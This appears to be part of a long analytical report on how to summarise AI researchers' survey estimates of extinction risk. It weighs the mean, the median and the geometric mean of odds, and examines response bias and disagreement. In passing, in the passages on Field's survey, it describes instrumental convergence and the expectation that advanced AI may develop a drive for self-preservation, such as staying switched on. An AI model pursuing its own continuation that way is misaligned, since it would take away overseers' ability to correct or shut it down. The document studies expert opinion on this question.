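When the median is 10% or less, the mean is at least about twice as high. When the median is 50%, the mean is close to it, since people have as much room to answer below the median as above it. For dates far in the future, the mean is lower than the median. Most respondents' forecasts make it nearly certain that every occupation will be automated by 2500, but a minority of doubters pull the mean well below the median. The extinction answers resemble the forecasts for early dates, with most near zero and a minority far above.

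Adamczewski found two large clusters in the forecasts for the automation of every occupation by 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and one near 100%. Neither the mean nor the median summarizes such divided opinion well, because few people hold a view near either. The extinction answers don't appear to have a second cluster that large, so their median is at least close to what many people answered.

The other half of the respondents gave a number of years for each of three fixed probabilities. Their median for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, but their mean was about 784,000 years, because the answers had no upper limit and some people typed enormous numbers. Answers to the extinction questions can't exceed 100%, so their mean can't be distorted in this way.

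### Ways to combine the answers

A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the answers at each end before averaging. Cutting 10% from each end of the invented group removes two zeros, the 70% and the 80%, and the remaining 16 answers average 10.8%. Cutting 25% from each end leaves ten answers, which average 7.1%. Cutting all but the middle two answers and averaging those gives the median.

Trimming nearly always lowers the mean when answers are skewed toward high values, even though it removes the same number of people from both ends. Dropping the two zeros takes nothing off the total of 323, while dropping the 70% and 80% takes off 150.

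The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to a tenfold difference between small probabilities. For example, 1% and 10% are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their product is 1 to 891, and the square root of that is about 1 to 29.8, or a probability of 3.2%. For 20 people, the calculation uses the twentieth root. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so some writers call the method "averaging log odds".

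Adamczewski compares this pair with another in which the lower answer is 0.1%.

| Two answers | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the bottom row, one of the two people's estimates is ten times lower. This reduces the mean by less than a tenth, but the geometric mean of odds by two-thirds. Adamczewski finds this behaviour appealing in theory, but recommends the geometric mean of odds only to people who take extreme answers at face value.

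### Zeros and where to put the floor

The geometric mean of odds for the invented group is zero, because three people answered zero and anything multiplied by zero is zero. It would still be zero if the other 17 all answered 90%. If someone else had answered 100%, which is infinite odds, the mean would be undefined.

To use the method, an analyst has to replace the zeros with another number. The data don't determine which number, because a zero may stand for anything from "impossible" to a fraction of a percent.

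| Each zero read as | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.001% | 16.2% | 2.6% |
| one in a billion | 16.2% | 0.7% |

The mean hardly changes, and the median stays at 5%. The geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of ten, although nobody has given new information. Its match with the median in the 0.1% row is a coincidence. Leaving out the three zeros doesn't help either, since it removes the least worried people and raises the result to 9.7%.

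Adamczewski had the same problem with the timelines. For nearly every year, many respondents' forecasts were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, so he couldn't use the geometric mean of odds without first adjusting the forecasts. He tried winsorising, which means replacing every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself. With limits of 10% and 90%, for example, answers of 0%, 1% and 5% all become 10%.

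Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean of the timeline forecasts was roughly what the geometric mean of odds would be after raising forecasts below 10% to 10% and lowering those above 90% to 90%. With the same limits, the invented group's geometric mean of odds is 16.7%, close to its ordinary mean of 16.15%. Using the mean is therefore a little like treating every answer below 10% as 10%. Adamczewski considers this quite an extreme degree of distrust, and it would be even more extreme on the extinction question, where it would change 11 of the 20 invented answers, including the median one.

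Limits of 1% and 99% would give 7.0%, and limits of 0.1% and 99.9% would give 5.0%. Because the result depends largely on the choice of limits, Adamczewski thinks the method is unsuitable for a headline figure. That seems right for the extinction questions too.

### The case for the mean

The mean is easiest to justify for deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk. Suppose a safety measure would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth, whatever that probability is. If each person in the invented group is equally likely to be right, the expected cut is a tenth of the mean, or 1.6 percentage points. A decision-maker who used the median would expect a cut of only half a point and undervalue the measure by a factor of about three. Most of the expected benefit comes from the chance that one of the four most worried people is right.

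An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the mean with a similar model. In the model, one of several experts has taken account of all the available information and gives reliable probabilities. The others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is the reliable one. Averaging the probabilities is then exactly the right thing to do.

Both arguments depend on giving everyone equal weight. Giving the four most worried people in the invented group half as much weight as the others would lower the mean from 16.15% to 11.6%. Some people who answer 50% may also have no estimate in mind, but the mean would still count their answers as predictions of even odds.

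AI researchers read many of the same papers and argue with one another, so it is also hard to believe that one of them is right about extinction and the rest add nothing. They may all be estimating the same thing and missing by different amounts. Suppose the most sensible estimate, given current knowledge, is 5%. One researcher gives that estimate, a second gives odds five times as high, and a third gives odds one-fifth as high. Their answers are 5%, 20.8% and 1.0%. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both 5%, but the mean is 9%, because the high answer is 15.8 percentage points above 5% and the low answer is only 4 points below it.

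Whether to report the mean or the median depends partly on why researchers disagree. If the high answers come from a theory of AI that might be correct, the mean gives that theory appropriate weight, but if they are mostly noise, the mean overstates the risk. ESPAI's answers probably contain some of both, since changing the wording of a question can be enough to shift them.

### The case for the median

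Careless and extreme answers have little effect on the median, as the five-person example showed. For the same reason, the median contains almost no information about how worried the upper half are. Nine people in the invented group answered 10% or more. If all nine had answered exactly 10%, the mean would have been 5.65%, and if all nine had answered 100%, it would have been 46.15%. The median would have been 5% in both cases, even though nearly half the group would have been certain of catastrophe in the second.

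The median is the better figure for answering the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace writes that people have often assumed or stated this, and gives that as a reason for asking researchers such an uncertain question. A small worried minority can't produce a median of 5%, but a mean of 16% could come from a field in which 16% of researchers are certain of extinction and the other 84% put the chance at zero.

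The median's other weakness is that it jumps between round numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out in *AI Impacts Survey*, soon after the 2023 results appeared, and argued that the "real" median is more like 8% than 5% or 10%. The smoothed medians calculated earlier suggest that he was right about the jumps, but that 8% may be slightly too high.

### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

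People who combine forecasts often prefer the geometric mean of odds to both the mean and the median. They argue, in part, that it responds sensibly to new evidence. Suppose three researchers put the chance of extinction at 1%, 10% and 50%, and all agree that some discovery is nine times more likely if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, their estimates should rise to 8.3%, 50% and 90%.

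The discovery raises the geometric mean of odds from 9.4% to 48.3%. Applying the rule directly to 9.4% also gives 48.3%, so the result is the same whether the group combines its answers before or after taking in the evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The mean lacks it, because the discovery raises the mean from 20.3% to 49.4%, while applying the rule directly to 20.3% gives 69.7%.

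This is an advantage over the mean but not over the median, at least for a single yes-or-no event. Multiplying everyone's odds by nine doesn't change their order, so the same person stays in the middle. The median in this example goes from 10% to 50%, as Bayes' rule requires.

The other argument is accuracy. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) compared methods of combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions, using answers from about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. In a reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the commenter SimonM says that averaging log odds and taking the median both "far outperform" the mean in the cases he cares about.

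The difference was modest in a test on 847 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Brier score in the table below is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Lower is better on both, and someone who always answered 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25.

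| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 |

These results only weakly support using the method on ESPAI. The Metaculus test used forecasts from 1% to 99%, so it included none of the zeros that ruin the calculation for the survey. People who forecast regularly on such sites also learn how their earlier forecasts turned out. ESPAI's respondents have had no such practice with human extinction, and nobody can score their answers.

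#### Objections and replies

The first complaint in *Average probabilities, not log odds* is that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, three experts might consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the combined probability of each event should be one-third, which is what the mean gives. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, or 97.5% in total.

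One reply is to scale the three numbers up until they total 100%. The essay's author answers that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C, which makes no sense. For ESPAI, this objection applies mainly to the five-outcome question, where the answers must total 100%. It counts at least as much against the median, since the five medians in 2023 added up to only 75%.

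A worse problem for a survey is that one bad answer can move the geometric mean of odds a long way, because log odds have no upper or lower limit. One bad answer among many can't move the ordinary mean far. In the invented group, one person changing their answer from 1% to one in a billion would lower the geometric mean of odds by more than half, even though they might have picked the number in a few seconds. Karger and colleagues' forecasters still disagreed about small probabilities by many orders of magnitude after months of discussion, so it would be rash to assume that survey respondents choose their tiny numbers with care.

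Defenders of the method reply that an extreme answer often reflects knowledge. One commenter on the essay gives the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket an excellent investment. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million, which is far closer to the majority's answer.

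Another commenter gives an example with the same numbers as the lottery, but in which the outlier is the one to trust. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider the length of the sequence and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers 1 in 10. Nobody can tell the two cases apart without knowing how people arrived at their answers.

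A third commenter tested the idea with a simulation. In it, evidence about an event builds up over time, and each expert looks at a random moment and reports the correct probability given the evidence so far. Experts who look later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so a method that gives extreme answers more influence should do better. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The essay's author first objected that the experts were overconfident, then withdrew the objection.

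The simulation shows that the method can be right when experts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that things they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Applying it to ESPAI would require assuming that the researchers nearest to zero have usually seen the most evidence. The survey doesn't support this assumption, since respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher answers than the others.

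#### Going beyond the average

Some forecasters go further and "extremise" the result, pushing it away from 50% by raising the combined odds to a power greater than 1. Satopää and colleagues got their best results this way. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than its members.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of this reasoning. Two experts start at 50%, find separate evidence against a claim, and each move to 25%. Their combined evidence should take them to 10%, lower than either estimate. But if both had started at 10% and moved to 25% after finding separate evidence *for* the claim, their combined evidence should take them to 50%. The right combined estimate depends on where people started, and AI researchers have no agreed starting point for extinction.

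Extremising would also change the survey's result greatly. With each zero read as 0.1% and a power of 2.5, the invented group's combined estimate falls from 5.0% to about 0.07%, or roughly 1 in 1,500. That power did slightly worse than no extremising on the Metaculus questions, so there is little reason to use it here. The same 20 answers can give a headline figure of 16%, 5% or less than 0.1%, depending on how they are combined, and few readers would notice that choice.

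### Choosing the headline

Grace and colleagues show the medians and means of the extinction answers side by side in their 2023 results. Their abstract instead gives the share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more. AI Impacts led with the median in its 2022 summary and reported it alongside that share in 2023.

The survey's two most famous results come from different methods. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's HLMI forecasts and took the mean of the curves, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 5% for extinction is a median. If they had used the mean for extinction too, the headline figure would have been 16%. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who sees the two numbers together would naturally assume that they describe the same "average researcher".

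Journalists mostly followed AI Impacts and used 5%, even though 16% would have made a more alarming headline. Gizmodo presented the median as a shared view, and its opening sentence also wrongly gave a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The question about losing control of AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Felton (2024), in the IFLScience article *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called the median a mean for both the general question and the 100-year version, whose actual mean was 14.4%.

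TIME avoided the problem by reporting that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. This is nearly the same information as the median but much harder to misread, because the wording makes clear that 5% is a threshold and that many respondents gave higher estimates.

If a report publishes several numbers, people may pick the one they like. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for full automation. Six gave only the date for every task (2047), one gave both dates, and none gave only the much later date for every occupation (2116). He therefore recommends combining the two into one result. That works for two versions of a similar question, but it doesn't make sense for a mean and a median, which measure different things about the same answers.

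Adamczewski's other recommendation, that summaries include the range covered by the middle half of respondents, applies better to extinction estimates. He is much more confident about it than about using the median, which he chose for the timelines largely for convenience. Mowshowitz also proposes a range, but across questions, with a "median of 5%-10% depending on framing, mean of 9%-19%". This is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake 5% to 10% for the spread of opinion, when it is only the spread of four medians.

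For the general question in 2023, a fuller summary would give the median, both quartiles and the mean. If there is room for only one number, the median is the better choice for describing what researchers think. The mean is suitable for calculating expected harm if the person doing the calculation is willing to weight all respondents' estimates equally.

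## Who answered, and whether the spread is real disagreement

The mean and the median describe only the researchers who answered. In 2023 that was 2,778 people, or 15% of those the organisers could reach. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the published estimates are too high and the minority with high answers looks larger than it is.

### How the organisers recruited people

Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. Their emails described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a pilot in which the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate. They also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

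A 15% response rate is ordinary for such a survey. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts points to a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons don't rule out bias, since the other surveys may also have been biased.

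In the 2023 survey, 95% of respondents finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so researchers who disliked the extinction questions didn't quit in large numbers. This is less certain for the 2022 survey, because 27% of its respondents didn't finish.

### The critics' case

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. If many sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

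Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she rarely answers requests for work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those who are "keen to have their voices heard". She also objects that the organisers left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. The organisers never invited people who publish only at those conferences, so a higher response rate wouldn't have included them.

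Other critics complained that only 149 and 162 people answered the two extinction questions in 2022. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace rightly replies to this kind of complaint that the organisers assigned the question versions at random, which leaves only random error. With 149 answers, a share of 47% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the much larger 2023 groups gave nearly the same answers. But the organisers assigned the versions after people had decided to respond, so random assignment can't correct for any bias in who responded.

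### What the data alone allow

On the general question in 2023, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, but only 15% of the researchers contacted responded. If all the others would have given less than 10%, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 47%, or 7%. If they would all have given 10% or more, the share would be 7% + 85%, or 92%. The mean among respondents was 16.2%. Among everyone contacted, it could be anywhere from 2.4%, if all the others would have answered 0%, to 87%, if they would all have answered 100%.

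Neither extreme is believable, since both require the other 85% of researchers to agree about something that divides respondents almost evenly. A more useful calculation starts from how much more likely worried researchers were to respond. If "worried" means someone who would give 10% or more, then

true odds of being worried = odds among respondents / relative likelihood of responding

| Worried researchers' likelihood of responding, relative to others | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | Share of everyone contacted at 10% or more |
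|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 11% | 22% | 64% |
| Equally likely | 15% | 15% | 47% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 19% | 13% | 37% |
| Twice as likely | 23% | 11% | 31% |
| 3 times as likely | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| 8 times as likely | 71% | 9% | 10% |

If almost no researchers in the field were worried, differences in response rates could not easily have produced a sample in which nearly half were. For the true share to be 10%, about 71% of worried researchers would have had to respond, compared with 9% of the rest.

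The median of 5% is more sensitive to who responded. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with such estimates were more than about 1.4 times (57.8/42.2) as likely to respond as the others, the median among everyone contacted would be below 5%, probably at another low answer such as 2% or 3%.

### Evidence that narrows the range

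Grace and colleagues report that 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey answered nothing. Among everyone who opened it, the share giving 10% or more would be 40% if all 492 had given less than 10%, and 55% if they had all given 10% or more. According to AI Impacts, people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentions extinction. So dislike of the questions can't have changed the results very much, at least among people who clicked on the link.

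The other 15,000 or so never opened the survey and could judge it only by the emails. These included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier waves, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022, Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Comparing response rates also couldn't reveal whether a logo attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

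A few people do refuse because of their opinions. In 2024, Grace gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 used it, and two mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of current ones. Grace says this might suggest that about 10% of non-respondents have such motives, though she doubts the figure is that high. Even if it is, and those people would all have given estimates below 10% while the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share of estimates at 10% or higher would fall only from 47% to 43%.

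Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median answer of 5% to the extinction questions, the same as all respondents. The organisers had asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and this group chose one of the lowest two options. These were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", which meant it had come up in conversation a few times. A researcher who can't remember thinking about the subject is unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it.

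This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the median, but it doesn't cover the upper end of the distribution. AI Impacts gives only the median for this group, so the share who answered 50% or more could be much lower than among all respondents.

The same is true of AI safety researchers, who Grace thinks were probably more likely to respond. Some of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. She uses the 10.3% of respondents who had thought about the subject "a great deal" as a rough upper limit on the share who were safety researchers. Even if everyone in that group gave at least 5% on the five-outcome question, removing them would leave 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or more, so the median would still be 5%. The mean could change more. If the same group averaged 50% on the general question, removing them would lower that question's mean from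 16.2% to 12.3%.

People who did select themselves by interest in the topic gave very different answers from ESPAI's respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the general question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the attendees weren't a sample of AI researchers, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later.

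Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey gives some reason to suspect that sceptics were less likely to answer ESPAI. Its median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than ESPAI's, and about 20% of the researchers invited took part, a slightly higher rate than ESPAI's. The difference in medians may instead come from the survey's definition of advanced AI.

Grace and colleagues compared public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. If opinion affected participation about as strongly as these traits did, worried researchers might have been up to about 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, or the reverse. The true share of researchers whose estimate is 10% or more would then be between 37% and 57%. The lower half of that range seems more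 likely, because in most known cases where the survey's subject affected participation, sceptics stayed away or safety researchers joined in.

The organisers could test this further by comparing people who replied to the first invitation with those who replied only after several reminders, since late repliers are often more like non-respondents. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers.

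### Differences between groups of respondents

Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to take part. Those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But Grace and colleagues found that those who did respond gave answers much like everyone else's.

| Group, 2023 | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
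| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That holds when seniority is measured by citations, but the share of respondents whose estimate was 5% or more falls steadily with years in the field. In the longest-serving group the share is 48%, about ten points lower than among all respondents, so that group's median must be below 5%.

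Region seems to matter a little more. The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 10% among graduates from Asia and 5% among those from Europe and North America. People from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, so correcting for region would shift the overall results slightly toward greater concern. The median was 5% for researchers in both industry and academia.

About one in ten respondents were women, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. If women were 15% of the field and their mean on the general question were ten points lower than men's, correcting for their underrepresentation would lower the overall mean by half a point.

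Prior thought makes a similar difference, with extinction medians of 9% for people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues' paper also reports that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, but the 71% must be a mistake. The paper gives the first group's median on that question as 5%, which is impossible if most of them answered above 10%. The 71% needs to be recalculated from the data file before anyone quotes it.

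These traits explain very little of the spread. On the general question, the standard deviation is 23 points, so the variance (its square) is 529. If respondents divide into two equal groups, the difference between the groups contributes the square of half the gap between their means to that variance. A gap of four points would contribute 4, or less than 1% of the total. A gap of ten points would contribute 25, or about 5%, and the standard deviation within each group would still be more than 22 points. Grace and colleagues report medians for these groups, not means, so the gaps between the means are unknown, but they would have to be very large to explain most of the variance.

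Two researchers with the same background disagree almost as much as two picked at random. Knowing that someone is a senior academic from Europe barely helps predict whether they would answer 1% or 30%.

### Opinion or noise

Many respondents may have no settled opinion and might give a different number a week later, in which case part of the spread would be noise. The similar results in 2022 and 2023 don't rule this out. If every respondent picked at random from the same set of popular numbers, the median and quartiles would still hardly change from year to year.

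A better test is to compare each person's answer to the five-outcome question with their answer to an extinction question. The public data for 2023 should allow this, but nobody appears to have published the comparison.

If both answers reflect the same opinion plus independent noise of equal size, the correlation between them is the share of the variance that comes from opinion. The table applies this to the standard deviation of 23 points on the general question.

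| Correlation between the two answers | SD of opinions | SD of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.6 points | 10.3 points |
| 0.5 | 16.3 points | 16.3 points |
| 0.2 | 10.3 points | 20.6 points |

Nearly all of the published spread would be real disagreement if the correlation were 0.8, but if it were 0.2, researchers' actual opinions would be less than half as spread out as their answers.

Real data would complicate this calculation. Respondents answered both questions within a survey that took about 16 minutes, so some may have repeated a number they remembered, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The questions also differ in wording and format, which would make respondents look less consistent. Because a few very high answers can dominate an ordinary correlation, an analyst should also check whether respondents rank in a similar order on both questions.

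The gap between the published means implies that the same person's two answers differ by at least 7.2 points on average. Some of that difference is probably a shift caused by the format rather than random noise.

Of the 2,752 people who answered the survey's questions about when AI would reach various milestones, 206 (7.5%) gave probabilities that fell over time at least once. Those answers can't be right, because a milestone can't be less likely to happen within 50 years than within 20. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, about 3% of the total, but not the same people's extinction estimates. Carelessness on this scale could add a few strange numbers to the extinction results, but it couldn't create the whole spread.

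Respondents may also underestimate how much they disagree, which would give them little reason to examine their own estimates. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view on the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed from a typical AI researcher's. Although their forecasts varied widely, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

Forecasters in Karger and colleagues' tournament still disagreed about extinction after four months of discussion. Haste can't explain those differences, so the tournament is evidence that disagreement about extinction can be real. But its forecasters had far more time to form an opinion than ESPAI's respondents did.

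The organisers could test most directly whether the spread is real disagreement by asking a few hundred respondents the same question again after a month, without showing them their earlier answers.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for beliefs that might explain why experts' estimates differ so much. He notes that computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

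Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He drew these from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The responses to four of the statements show how divided the sample was.

| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
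| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that we can switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". If people had answered at random, their answers to one statement wouldn't predict their answers to another, so at least part of the disagreement is real.

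Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. He asked how familiar people were with terms from AI safety research. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

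A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Squaring it shows that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variance in opinions about whether the risks are overstated. Even that may come largely from the safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most, knew the terms well, and strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. If their familiarity was about two standard deviations above everyone else's, they could produce the whole correlation even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the others.

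It is also unclear whether learning the arguments makes people worried or worried people look for the arguments. To test the first possibility, Field gave each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether years of reading would change someone's mind, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

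Many researchers explain the divide the opposite way. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". They may have been thinking of the general public rather than their colleagues. Still, the two surveys suggest that people on each side could easily believe the other side would agree if it knew more.

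Field's sample had a 10% response rate, and he recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship he took part in himself. His results are therefore more useful for showing which beliefs go together than for estimating how common they are. He also didn't ask for a probability of extinction. Someone who thinks AI will remain a controllable tool would presumably give a low probability, but no survey has measured how much of ESPAI's spread this belief explains. Adding two or three of Field's statements to the next ESPAI survey would show whether they explain the spread better than region and seniority do.

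### The respondents' forecasting record

Even if the disagreement is real, the respondents may be poor forecasters. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in prediction, and that such varied answers can't all be close to the truth. Events have since tested some of the survey's forecasts of AI capabilities, but none of its forecasts of extinction.

Experts have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives several examples, including two ESPAI milestones that experts thought were years away: writing a good high-school history essay and answering easily searchable questions better than an expert. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input, within 27 years. But in November 2026, AI helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis,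 which is one of those problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The forecasts also changed quickly. In 2022, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047, so at least one of the two forecasts must have been well off.

Averaging many people's forecasts cancels errors only when some people guess too high and others too low. If most researchers expect slower progress than actually occurs, their average forecast will be too slow, however many take part. The extinction estimates could also have a shared error, but researchers' past forecasts of when AI would advance don't show whether those estimates are too high or too low. Faster progress might be a reason to raise them, because it could leave less time to make AI safe. But a researcher who thinks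 advanced AI will be easy to control could be wrong about when it arrives and still be right about the risk.
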